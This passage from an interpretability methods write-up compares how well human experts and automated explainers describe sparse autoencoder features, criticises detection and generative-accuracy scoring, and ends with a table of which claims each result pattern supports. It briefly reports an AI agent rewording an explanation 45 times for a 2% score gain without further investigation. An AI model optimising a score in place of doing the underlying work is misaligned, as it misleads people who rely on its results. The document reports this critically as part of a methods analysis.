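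In other cases, the scoring seems to have caused the difference. For one feature, Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while an expert's explanation, which covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Anyone who understood the expert's explanation would still mark every passage containing "so far", and few random passages would contain the other two phrases, so the lower score must come mostly from how the scorer applied the longer wording. For another feature, an expert wrote that it anticipates a next word related to applications. That explanation scored 55%, against 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input, but a correct statement about what comes next can't raise a detection score.

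Earlier results also count against the idea that people are bad at writing explanations. In the comparison by Paulo and colleagues, human explanations matched the best models on detection and fuzzing and beat them on simulation. The result here probably differs because of the style of explanation and because the scorer had also written the competing explanations. The nearly equal embedding scores fit this reading, but these scores barely differ between any of the sources, so the metric may just be insensitive.

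On balance, the study is better evidence that detection and fuzzing miss some of what the experts captured than that the experts understood the features less. But 27 features and one scorer are too few to determine how much of the gap each cause explains. To find out, people could do the detection task with all three sets of explanations. If they do well with the experts' explanations, the problem was Haiku's scoring, but if they also struggle, it was the explanations themselves.

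Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the quality of the SAE may set a ceiling on the scores. The experts' low scores don't support this, because a ceiling would limit only high scores. A simple script that tried several strategies for each feature and kept the best-scoring result beat both Delphi and the agent. Higher scores were therefore possible, though choosing by score exaggerates the gain. The agent once reworded an explanation 45 times for a 2% improvement without investigating the feature further.

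### Explainers trained on a score

Training can give an explainer the same tendency. *SAEExplainer* trains a model that takes a feature's vector as input and first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. The explainer then writes six candidate explanations for each new feature. Another model writes four texts from each candidate, and the candidate's score is the highest activation that any of the four produces. The explainer learns to prefer higher-scoring candidates to lower-scoring ones, and the process then runs a second time.

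The paper's main measure is *generative accuracy*, the percentage of ten new texts, written from an explanation, that activate the feature to at least half its highest recorded activation. On 300 unseen features from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the trained explainer scored 58.4%, compared with 33.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels. In a paired comparison, it led GPT-5 by 5.9 points (95% interval 2.2 to 9.7), based on a score of 52.5% for GPT-5. The main results list GPT-5 at 54.5%, which would reduce the lead to 3.9 points. They also list Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55.7%, with no paired test.

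Generative accuracy uses different prompts from the training but measures almost the same ability. Both reward explanations that help a model write strongly activating text, so neither penalises an explanation for being too narrow. In one of the paper's examples, a text about film titles containing *Hates* reached an activation of 12.4, although the highest on record was 3.0. The explanation clearly includes a powerful trigger, but it may not cover the feature's ordinary activity.

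When the team increased the number of candidates from two to ten, generative accuracy rose but the score on the output test fell, which is a sign of this trade-off. They conclude that selecting for the highest activation narrows the meaning of the explanations.

A test with people still suggests that much of the improvement is real. Three annotators read explanations without knowing their source and chose which of two similar texts activated the feature. Out of 50 features, they averaged 43.7 correct with the trained explainer's explanations, 40.7 with Claude's, 37.3 with GPT-5's and 31 with Neuronpedia's default ones. Guessing would average 25. However, the active text always came from the top of the activation range, so this test would also fail to reveal when an explanation is too narrow. Detection on passages from the whole range would be a better check.

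FADE reports a similar case, in which an explainer trained on descriptions with high simulation scores had slightly better clarity than the paper's own prompted pipeline, but clearly lower responsiveness and purity. An explainer that was trained on a metric, or used it to choose among drafts, therefore needs a final test on a metric that misses different errors.

### From results to claims

The table assumes that each win exceeds the noise and that both explainers saw the same evidence, except where it says otherwise.

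| Pattern of results | Permitted claim | What would support a stronger claim |
|---|---|---|
| A wins on detection only | A's explanations are better for finding passages that activate the feature | A win on fuzzing or simulation, which test the exact words |
| A wins on fuzzing only | A's explanations fit the active words better | A win on detection, and a check that the marks alone don't give the answers |
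| A wins with one scorer only | A's explanations suit that scorer | Agreement between two scorers from outside both explainers' families |
| A wins on one subject only | A is better on that subject's features | Several more subjects, including some related to neither explainer |
| A and B each do better on their own features | There may be an own-model advantage | Tests with other explainers and without shared coordinates |
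| A wins against random passages but not hard negatives | A identifies the general topic better | Hard negatives that a good explanation could separate |
| A wins with one prompt only | That explainer and prompt work well together | The best prompt for each explainer, chosen on other features |
| A's pipeline wins, but swapping the explainers changes little | A's pipeline is better, mostly for other reasons | Swaps of the remaining components, alone and together |
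| A wins on input tests but not output tests | A describes better what activates the features | Steering tests, if the aim is to change behaviour |
| A wins only on the metric it trained on | The training improved that metric | A metric that penalises the likely shortcut |
| A scores higher, but people prefer B's explanations | A's explanations work better for that scorer | People doing the scorer's task without knowing the source |
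| Neither wins, and the interval is wide | The experiment can't tell them apart | More features, or more prompts and draws |
| Neither wins, and the interval is narrow | They are about equal on this test | Harder items, in case the test can't separate good explanations |
| A wins across metrics, outside scorers and subjects | A is generally better at describing what activates features | Tests of whether the features matter to what the subject does |
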